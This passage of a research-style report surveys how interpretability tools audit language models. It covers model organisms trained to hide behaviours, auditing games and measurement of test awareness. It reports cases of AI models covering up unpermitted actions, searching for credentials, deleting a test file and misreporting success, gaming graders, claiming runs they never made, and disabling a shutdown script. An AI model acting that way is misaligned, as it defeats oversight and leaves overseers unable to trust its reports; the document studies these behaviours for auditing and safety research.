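Researchers might also find failures by studying a model's internals and predicting where it will fail. Lee and colleagues propose this, using their example of translation into Spanish. They imagine that nobody has thought of gender bias, but a researcher studying how the model represents professions finds that the direction for "doctor" overlaps with the direction for "male". This suggests testing the model on sentences about female doctors, which nobody had thought to do.

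The researcher could also use the overlap to predict where the problem should not occur. Suppose the model represents "male" as (0.6, 0.8), "doctor" as (1, 0) and "teacher" as (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives an overlap with "male" of 0.6 for "doctor" and 0 for "teacher". The researcher should therefore expect the model to make female doctors masculine more often than female teachers. If it makes both masculine equally often, the explanation is wrong.

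Lee and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. The many ways to measure overlap predict different failures, so the researcher has to choose one before seeing the results. A direction that stands for gender in familiar text may stand for something else in unfamiliar text, where the prediction matters. Lee and colleagues also find that none of the four families of methods they judge, including sparse autoencoders and probes, clearly meets all three of their standards for explanations.

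A model may also contain a shortcut without using it, or not learn one that its training data makes available. Researchers found that popular datasets for testing whether one sentence follows from another let a model guess the answer from only one of the sentences. Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily rely on this shortcut. An overlap between two directions is therefore a reason to test whether the model uses a shortcut, but doesn't show that it does.

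This approach is most useful where a wrong prediction does little harm. If a team tests ten suggestions drawn from a model's internals and two reveal real failures, it has used its time well, provided that it also tests ten suggestions from people who know nothing about the internals. Without that comparison, it can't tell whether the internals helped.

### Distinctions that have no human name

The researcher in the translation example still needs to recognise "doctor" and "male". In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether models also use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. They call these xeno-representations, and argue that researchers rarely find any because their methods are designed to find things people can name. For instance, a probe needs labelled examples, and researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by whether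 people can label its features.

Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. A model with only 10 possible internal states would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible groupings of those states. The number doubles with each additional state, so a real model has far more possible groupings than anyone could describe briefly. But nearly all of them are arbitrary, and the argument doesn't show that a trained model uses any that people couldn't understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is a question for experiments.

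One proposal is to look for a pattern of activity that meets three conditions: researchers can find it again in different contexts, changing it has a consistent effect on what the model does, and descriptions of it keep failing or contradicting one another. The proposed checks are to compare each change with random changes of the same size and to test the effect on fresh data. One imagined example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, an exception in a law and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" comes close to describing it, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

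The third condition is the weak one, because descriptions also fail when a pattern mixes several ordinary concepts, when the researchers used poor examples, or when nobody has tried hard enough. The few neuron poles that Cammarata's audits left unexplained would be a sensible place to start looking, but a better description could later show that any of them represents a familiar concept.

An organisation can use a pattern in a model's internal activity even if nobody has described what it represents. Suppose an agent that manages a company's files sometimes deletes the wrong ones, and an undescribed direction in the model's activations is active before 30 of 40 wrong deletions but before only 1% of correct ones. If suppressing the direction prevents most of the wrong deletions and a random change of the same size doesn't, the company can have the agent stop and ask a person whenever the direction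 is active. The company would still need to test the agent on each new kind of task, because without a description it has little basis for predicting where else the direction matters.

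## Do these methods find problems that were planted on purpose?

We can't tell how many faults an audit of an ordinary model missed, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. Researchers therefore build "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave in a chosen way, and test whether auditors who haven't been told about the misbehaviour can identify it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that an AI agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. Because the sample is small, the agent's true success rate on behaviours of this kind could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but an audit of an ordinary model can't provide even that rough an estimate.

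### A study that never existed

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores replies as a stand-in for human judgement. If the reward model has biases, the language model may learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues planted a motive to exploit such biases in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

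Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages in the model's training. In the first, the training text included documents about a nonexistent research paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but one was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

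To win, auditors had to find the motive behind these habits, and three of the four teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The tools included sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

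Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the successful interpretability tools in this game worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. In a real case, that data might be very rare, or no particular documents might be responsible.

### Auditors that can play more than once

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can play the same game repeatedly because it starts each run with no memory of the last, so researchers can give it different tools and count how often it wins with each.

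Anthropic built such an agent and gave it chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. It won the reward model game only 13% of the time and tended to fix on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Repetition alone could explain a gain of this size. If four independent agents each win 13% of the time, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%, although somebody then has to recognise the right report among the four. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on a new one.

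The agents' success depended heavily on the data the researchers had used to train the SAE. They could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may in effect be a complicated search engine for incriminating data. It may also have no feature for an idea that appears rarely in its training text, or that the model pieced together from many documents.

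### Finding the motive without the training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, to the same game. They trained an NLA and a new SAE on general text with nothing about the Oxford study, so neither tool could simply index the documents. The NLA still had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under audit, with whatever that model had learned. A company auditing its own model could also start an NLA from a copy of that model.

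The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the published game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. A report won only if it established that the model had knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon; a list of strange habits was not enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grading instructions until Opus's grades matched theirs, and then made no further changes. They had also added a clause that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which an earlier version had undervalued. The clause was reasonable, but because of it the win rates can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

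| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| First stage only, including the fake documents | No gain | No reliable gain |
| Both stages | More wins | No reliable gain |

When the agent succeeded without training data, it typically asked the model for something like a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the reply. The NLA's output described the chocolate as a known reward model bias or something similar. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

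Agents that could search only the first stage's data did better than agents that could search everything. The first group tended to search for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost at once, so the NLA added nothing. Agents with all the data did worse because they wrongly assumed that the fault came from the second stage and mostly searched there.

The NLA's success also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers placed it just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias there. NLAs placed two thirds of the way through often described individual habits but did not mention reward models. The same researchers used that later position when they tested NLAs on three ordinary Claude models, so an auditor without the earlier finding could easily have chosen the later layer and missed the motive.

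The NLA helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to a cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of individual habits they found. A success rate of 12–15% is a real improvement on under 3%. However, more than five runs in six still failed, even though the researchers had designed the model's fault to have a single underlying cause.

### Questioning the model or looking inside it

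One game can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that passes a programming test by hard-coding the expected answers.

Each behaviour had four versions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. All of them then learned not to confess to it. Some learned only by imitating replies with the confession edited out. The others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, which generally made them more secretive.

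An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. With only ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time, partly because a habit such as flattering everyone shows up in normal conversation.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
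| The model writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had run | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the tested model's activations. They worked well because a helper model tried many varied prompts at once. Without the helper, the agent often used the same techniques badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the tested model to continue raw text, it never did.

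White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% across five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone and 86.6% with the best black-box tool. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty hurt the agent's performance because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

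A tool can also produce the right evidence without the agent using it. For the model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent made better use of the SAE with a model that was biased against AI regulation. Features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy, and it identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

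Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might use more of the evidence. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report their learned behaviours, and an agent with this tool beat all the earlier methods on the same 56 models. White-box tools may still be needed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

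Comparisons like these are unfair to black-box methods if they leave out asking the model to explain itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these pieces. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low and logging is off. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one that cited other information. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

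When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they didn't, tools that measured how much each piece of information affected the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. They seemed mostly to detect facts the model was reading, such as the level of oversight, rather than the facts that decided its answer.

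Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add for an ideal predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool gives about the model's decision beyond what the examples, the model's own explanation and the new case already provide. If I is 0.02, the gain can be at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already gives its full rule, I is zero and no tool can help, however accurately it reads the activations.

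### Planted faults and natural ones

All of this evidence comes from models that somebody trained to have a fault, usually by briefly training a finished model further. Real faults more often develop during the main training, alongside everything else the model learns.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how well tools find it. They planted three harmless quirks in small open models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusting the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. If the tools had measured only how strongly a model had a quirk, they should have done about equally well on every version.

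The results varied widely. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into the original data for one of the model's normal training stages. An investigator using an activation oracle found the quirk in only about 11% of tests on these models, compared with 41% for directly trained models in general. Having a second model learn a quirk by imitating the first model's replies also lowered the rate, to 16%. The researchers suggest that the usual method leaves traces because its training texts are written in an unnatural style. A model that learns from another's ordinary replies doesn't pick up these traces.

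Researchers often dilute the training data with unrelated text to make the tests more realistic. Earlier research had found that this hid the traces, but Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, dilution made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Most of the best results required the original model for comparison, but developers often have no clean version of a commercial model.

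Careless training can damage a model and make a planted fault harder to read, so artificial faults aren't always easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) examined 19 models with planted faults and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. They also retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method. Some of the originals had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and produced nothing when asked for a reason. Questioning such a model will fail, but that isn't evidence that it would fail on a commercial model that can still hold a conversation.

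Wang and colleagues propose limiting the damage by averaging the parameters before and after the extra training:

merged parameters = (1 − q) × original + q × trained

If a parameter was 2.0 before training and 3.0 after, and q is 0.7, the merged value is 2.7. A lower q keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the fault, so researchers have to look for a value that preserves both the fault and the model's normal behaviour.

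The most direct evidence comes from faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts at explaining some code, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that picks random numbers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

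The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help to predict the results of such edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions, although earlier studies had found each of them useful on planted faults. The result was the same with models from OpenAI and Google.

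Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A planted secret appears in the activations even when nothing in the prompt accounts for it. If a model represents the word "gold" while answering a question about the weather, an auditor can guess that "gold" is the secret. A natural fault usually has its cause in the prompt, so the auditor expects to see that cause in the activations anyway. The tools generally described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. That link appeared in NLA descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

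The test put the tools at a disadvantage because the researchers did not let the predictor alter prompts or activations, which would have amounted to running the experiment. They therefore could not test steering or patching. They also studied only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain, and investigating that costs about $1–2 and needs no interpretability tool. The tools matter most for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Failure on easier questions suggests that the tools may also fail on these.

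Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the published cases in which NLAs had explained a model's odd behaviour, including Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies. They found that in each case Opus could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The developers might not have thought of the cause themselves, but asking a capable model for possible causes is an easy first step.

### Who decides what counts as a find

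The designers of a game decide in advance which discoveries count. In the 56-model benchmark, only the planted behaviour counts, but Llama 3.3 also has faults of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. If an agent finds one of these real problems, the grader still marks the attempt as a failure unless another of the agent's guesses matches the planted behaviour.

Tools built for one kind of fault have a similar limitation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews detectors for several kinds of fault, including backdoors and cheating on tasks, and concludes that researchers have to specify in advance which behaviour each one should look for. Most also need labelled examples. A detector's score on the fault it was built for doesn't show how many other kinds of fault it would miss.

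Games should also include models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by accusing every model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure this way. A person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier test than the reward model game. Five models are also too few to estimate error rates precisely. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time, and one who wrongly accuses 78% of harmless models would still clear both 5% of the time.

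## What have developers found by looking inside models before release or after an incident?

Developers investigating a real fault have no planted answer to compare their findings with, so they have to check each reading of a model's internals another way. Anthropic has published many such readings, some from tests before a model's release and others from models that had already misbehaved inside the company.

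### Two odd behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed first language, and the researchers tested this explanation in several ways. In one prompt, the most obvious hint of Russia was the word "vodka". The descriptions mentioned Russian at points before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

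They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned another foreign language. Random mentions of languages would not have produced this pattern. The researchers later found mismatched prompts and replies in the training data, which was the best check because it doesn't depend on the NLA.

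Another case began with an automated test in which Opus 4.6 ignored the results of its own tools. A user asked it to solve a sum by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model was deceiving the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before running the tool and then relied on that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone.

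They checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question. Both the early answer and the tool's result influenced the reply, the early answer more strongly. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic. The claim that the model had no plan to deceive is less certain because it depends on the absence of any such plan from the NLA's output.

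### Rule-breaking by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes more serious behaviour. On rare occasions, early versions that staff were already using took actions they had no permission to take, then tried to hide them. Anthropic examined whether the model had represented these actions as wrong at the time.

In one case, the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the source, and gave a wider margin of error than it needed so that the answer would not look suspicious. This motive was visible in its written reasoning. Its internals were more useful for judging whether the model had meant to cheat when it ran the search.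 No worrying SAE features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the NLA's descriptions were consistent with this. Anthropic concluded that the search was probably an accident.

In another case, the model lacked the credentials it needed for a task and searched for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. To test whether the feature caused the search, Anthropic changed its strength and let the model continue from the same point. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely and a larger one made it less likely. The feature seems to represent both the risky idea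 and the fact that it is risky, so its activity alone doesn't reliably predict what the model will do.

Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked the model to delete. It took records of sessions containing such actions, cut them off just before the action, and had the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to do damage when it first wrote out some reasoning. Strengthening the model's internal directions for calm and relaxed emotions reduced this reasoning and increased the damage, while strengthening those for frustration or careful thinking had the opposite effect. In unaltered sessions, calm was also stronger on average just before a destructive action.

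These tools did not explain why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. The effects of individual features often changed during training, so Anthropic could not attribute the change in behaviour to any of them. It had more success with a simple search of the training data for key phrases and commands.

Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor training. It chose features for concepts such as deception and distress, flagged transcripts in which they were unusually active, and had Claude sort these into groups for people to review. In one flagged transcript, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered doing this. Emptying the files worked, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral ones. Anthropic sometimes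 corrected training problems this monitoring revealed, but never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activity. That partly preserves the independence Amodei wanted for an internal test.

### How to measure whether a model suspects a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

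Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to measure test awareness. They pick 50 tokens at random from the model's replies in a conversation and have the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model then judges whether each description refers to a test. If any of them does, the whole conversation counts as showing test awareness. The judge must distinguish a reference to a test from a remark that a question looks like part of a chemistry exam. Its verdicts matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

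Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measurement moved in the same direction.

They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions by Anthropic's staff (4%), and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in anything it wrote. The 5% threshold is only approximate, because two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

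Next, they altered the model's activations along a direction that separates a prompt stating that the model is being tested from a similar prompt without that statement. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added this direction, and fell on all six when they subtracted it. This shows that the NLA can detect such a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is a belief.

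Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance. This is the most useful of the three checks for teams that design tests, because they can make the same change themselves.

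The score depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample, so a score of 20% is not the model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested. If signs of awareness occur independently on a fixed share s of tokens, the chance of finding at least one in n tokens is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of tokens with a sign | Flagged with 50 tokens | Flagged with 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
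| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The method can therefore show that one evaluation arouses more suspicion than another, if researchers sample both in the same way. It can also miss suspicion completely. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing. If 20 tokens in a reply of 4,000 mention a test, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. Random sampling explains only part of the gap, because even tokens right next to the model's written remark often showed no sign of awareness.

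A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the model might not have considered this until asked, and a deceptive model might lie. An NLA processes one activation at a time, so the researchers think it is less able to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation.

### How often Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test

Anthropic's main behavioural test of Mythos Preview consisted of 2,300 sessions in which another model invented situations and probed how Mythos Preview responded. Anthropic removed the sessions that openly mentioned a test, then used the NLA to describe the activation just before each of Mythos Preview's replies. The descriptions showed no sign of awareness of being tested in 83.0% of these turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. In most of the last group, the model didn't mention the possibility of a test.

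The system card's summary gives a higher figure, about 29% of transcripts. This counts conversations instead of turns, and a sign of awareness can appear in any turn of a conversation. If each of four turns had an independent 7.6% chance of containing one, 27% of conversations would contain at least one. A session can include dozens of conversations, and most sessions contained some sign of awareness, perhaps partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

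In about 2,700 turns of real coding work by staff, only seven (0.3%) showed signs that the model suspected a test. The contrast with actual tests suggests that the method detects something about them. The evidence would be more convincing if the real work had included comparable emergencies, because the model was most suspicious in dramatic situations, such as an impending shutdown or the discovery of a crime.

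The model often behaved well for reasons with no obvious connection to a test. In one session, a simulated user asked it to help buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, citing the danger of nuclear proliferation, while the NLA's descriptions referred to the situation as a safety evaluation. The descriptions can't show whether the model would have refused a real buyer.

To find out whether suspicion affected behaviour, Anthropic weakened three directions in an early version of the model. These represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it. Power-seeking and attempts at self-preservation hardly changed, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The altered model still misbehaved less than an unaltered Opus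 4.6. Anthropic concluded that its tests gave a reasonably complete picture of the model, but that making them realistic remained a problem.

### Later models and weaker agreement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, compares three ways to measure how aware the model is that it is being tested. The first is the share of 300 sampled tokens whose NLA descriptions mention a test, the second uses probes, and the third asks the model afterwards how likely it is that the conversation was a test. Scores on all three were higher for tests than for real coding sessions, and higher for more suspicious scenarios.

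But the three methods agreed only weakly about which conversations aroused suspicion. The probes gave scenarios built from real coding sessions about the same scores as real use, while the other two methods scored those scenarios much higher than real use. Either the methods measure different things that are all called awareness, or some of them are inaccurate. A company that used only the probes might conclude that its tests were realistic enough.

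Making tests more realistic may also fail to remove a model's suspicion in some situations, however well a team simulates them. If a model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to undermine security, it might suspect a test even if the note were real. Suspicion would matter less in such a test, because the model would be equally suspicious in the real situation. Anthropic can't check this because it has no reliable source of real conversations with such high stakes.

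It repeated the suppression experiment on Mythos 5, this time changing the activations much less. Of the three directions, only suppressing the one for behaving differently when observed clearly reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour. Some control directions changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, although they were made from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

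In the conversations that changed most, the model often still wrote in its reasoning that there was a problem, but then went ahead or left the problem out of its reply. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may help the model act on concerns more than it helps the model notice them. If so, a monitor that reads only the reasoning could find the right concern and wrongly predict that the model will act on it.

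Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did. Such remarks are easier to count than internal signs of suspicion, but an increase could mean either that the model suspects a test more often or that it is more likely to write its suspicion down.

### Reasoning about an unseen grader

During training, a program or another model often grades each attempt, so a model may learn to get high grades instead of doing the task well. Anthropic first saw internal signs of this in Mythos Preview. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros, which are small programs inside a document. The model used macros anyway and added an unused line to claim that it hadn't. It wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA described the line as a way to mislead one. In another task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass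 without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deletion was not modification, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens and included a worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

SAE features confirmed only part of this. One feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found none for thinking about a grader. It trusted the NLA because the references to graders were so frequent, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This also weakens the evidence that the database search was an accident, since the SAE may not have learned the features that would suggest otherwise. Anthropic did not test whether the thoughts about graders affected what Mythos Preview did in these two cases.

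It did run such a test on a version of Mythos 5. Awareness of graders was common in coding tasks where a model graded the style of the work, and it increased during training. Most of this awareness was passive, meaning the descriptions noted only that a grader existed. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases. Probes generally supported the NLA's findings, but SAEs again failed to detect this awareness.

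Anthropic then weakened the directions for grader awareness. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it had followed instructions, so these habits depended partly on grader awareness. Its grades also fell, although the content of its solutions mostly stayed the same.

In real use, where awareness of graders was low, the habits might then disappear. It would be harmless if a model stopped praising itself, but more serious if it stopped checking for errors. But when Anthropic made the training prompts look more like real use, the habits became much less common while measured awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits. Anthropic did not consider the results alarming and made no changes to training in direct response.

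### What the models left out of their replies

Anthropic ran probes on every transcript from most of Mythos 5's later training, a much wider search than the one for Mythos Preview. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA to look for differences between what the model wrote and what it represented internally.

In one session, a placeholder had replaced an image, but the model described the picture in detail as if it could see it. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly identified the reply as invented. In another session, a user asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base, but the model stopped after one search. The NLA's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although a counter showed 2.43 million left. Anthropic thinks this mistake partly explains why the model stopped, but a description alone doesn't establish the cause. Knowing the cause would help developers choose a remedy,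 because fixing a misread token budget differs from fixing a tendency to do too little work.

Some descriptions are even harder to interpret. When a simulated user asked whether the model would agree to retraining, the model calmly declined and promised not to sabotage anything. The NLA's descriptions of the same reply referred to weighing sabotage and to the company as an adversary. Anthropic warns against treating these descriptions as the model's real attitude. The conversation was already about the model's autonomy, so the NLA may have described ideas the model was representing but had not adopted. The model's behaviour showed no serious resistance.

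Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports similar findings, all from an early version of the model. In one coding session, the model wrote that one of its game strategies had won "in my runs", although it had no means of running anything. The transcript alone proves this was false. The NLA adds evidence that the model represented the statement as false, which would make it closer to a lie than a mistake.

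In other cases, the model apparently regarded the situation as fake and took an unauthorised action. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better. Mistaking a real situation for a test can also be dangerous, because the model may be careless with real computers it believes are simulated. Anthropic now tests for this by measuring how often a model does serious harm after concluding that its surroundings aren't real.

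### Problems that the internal checks missed

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent. During that time, employees from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments, including a version of the behavioural test that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated. They found no coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour, including the cover-ups, emerged only when staff used the model for real work.

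Anthropic gives three reasons. Its automated investigator struggles to simulate very long tasks, a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of real use, and the worst behaviour was rare. Later monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. At a rate of one in a million, a team that read 2,300 sessions would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing one. Better tools for reading activations would not help if the behaviour never occurred in the sessions examined.

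The same problem arose with the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught these incidents and its internal evaluations did not. An outside partner also caught Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, which Anthropic rated as a minor incident. In response to such cases, the company added tests for attempts to leave a test environment and for reasoning that conveniently favours the task at hand. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents, rather than anything its interpretability tools had found.

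Anthropic mostly applied the NLA to Mythos 5.1 transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. This is a sensible use of an expensive tool, but it is unlikely to reveal a hidden motive in a conversation that looks normal.

### Who can examine the internals

All these findings come from Anthropic, which built and sells the models it was judging. It also chose which transcripts to examine and which examples to publish. To its credit, it has published findings that count against its own tests, but outsiders cannot check whether the examples are typical.

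Much of the examination also depends on Claude. The NLA begins as a copy of the model under study, and other Claude models act as the investigator, grade the descriptions and sort the results before people review a selection. If these models share a blind spot, several checks that seem separate could miss the same thing.

Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group METR, also examined some of these models, but Anthropic's accounts of their work mostly describe what the models did and wrote. Customers of closed models can't normally read activations, and outsiders have trouble checking even ordinary test scores. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the strongest benchmark results could not be independently reproduced. Researchers can use the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models to test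 the method, but not to check what it found in Claude.

Other developers' best-known investigations did not require access to the models' activations. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery by reviewing its own changes to training, and Google DeepMind read Gemini's chain of thought to work out why it had disabled a shutdown script. Neither case shows what those companies' tools for reading activations can find. An outside auditor could repeat the Gemini experiment by changing the prompt and watching what the model did. To check whether Mythos Preview internally represented a grader while it deleted a test file, the auditor would need Anthropic's permission, the right version of the model and the original transcript.
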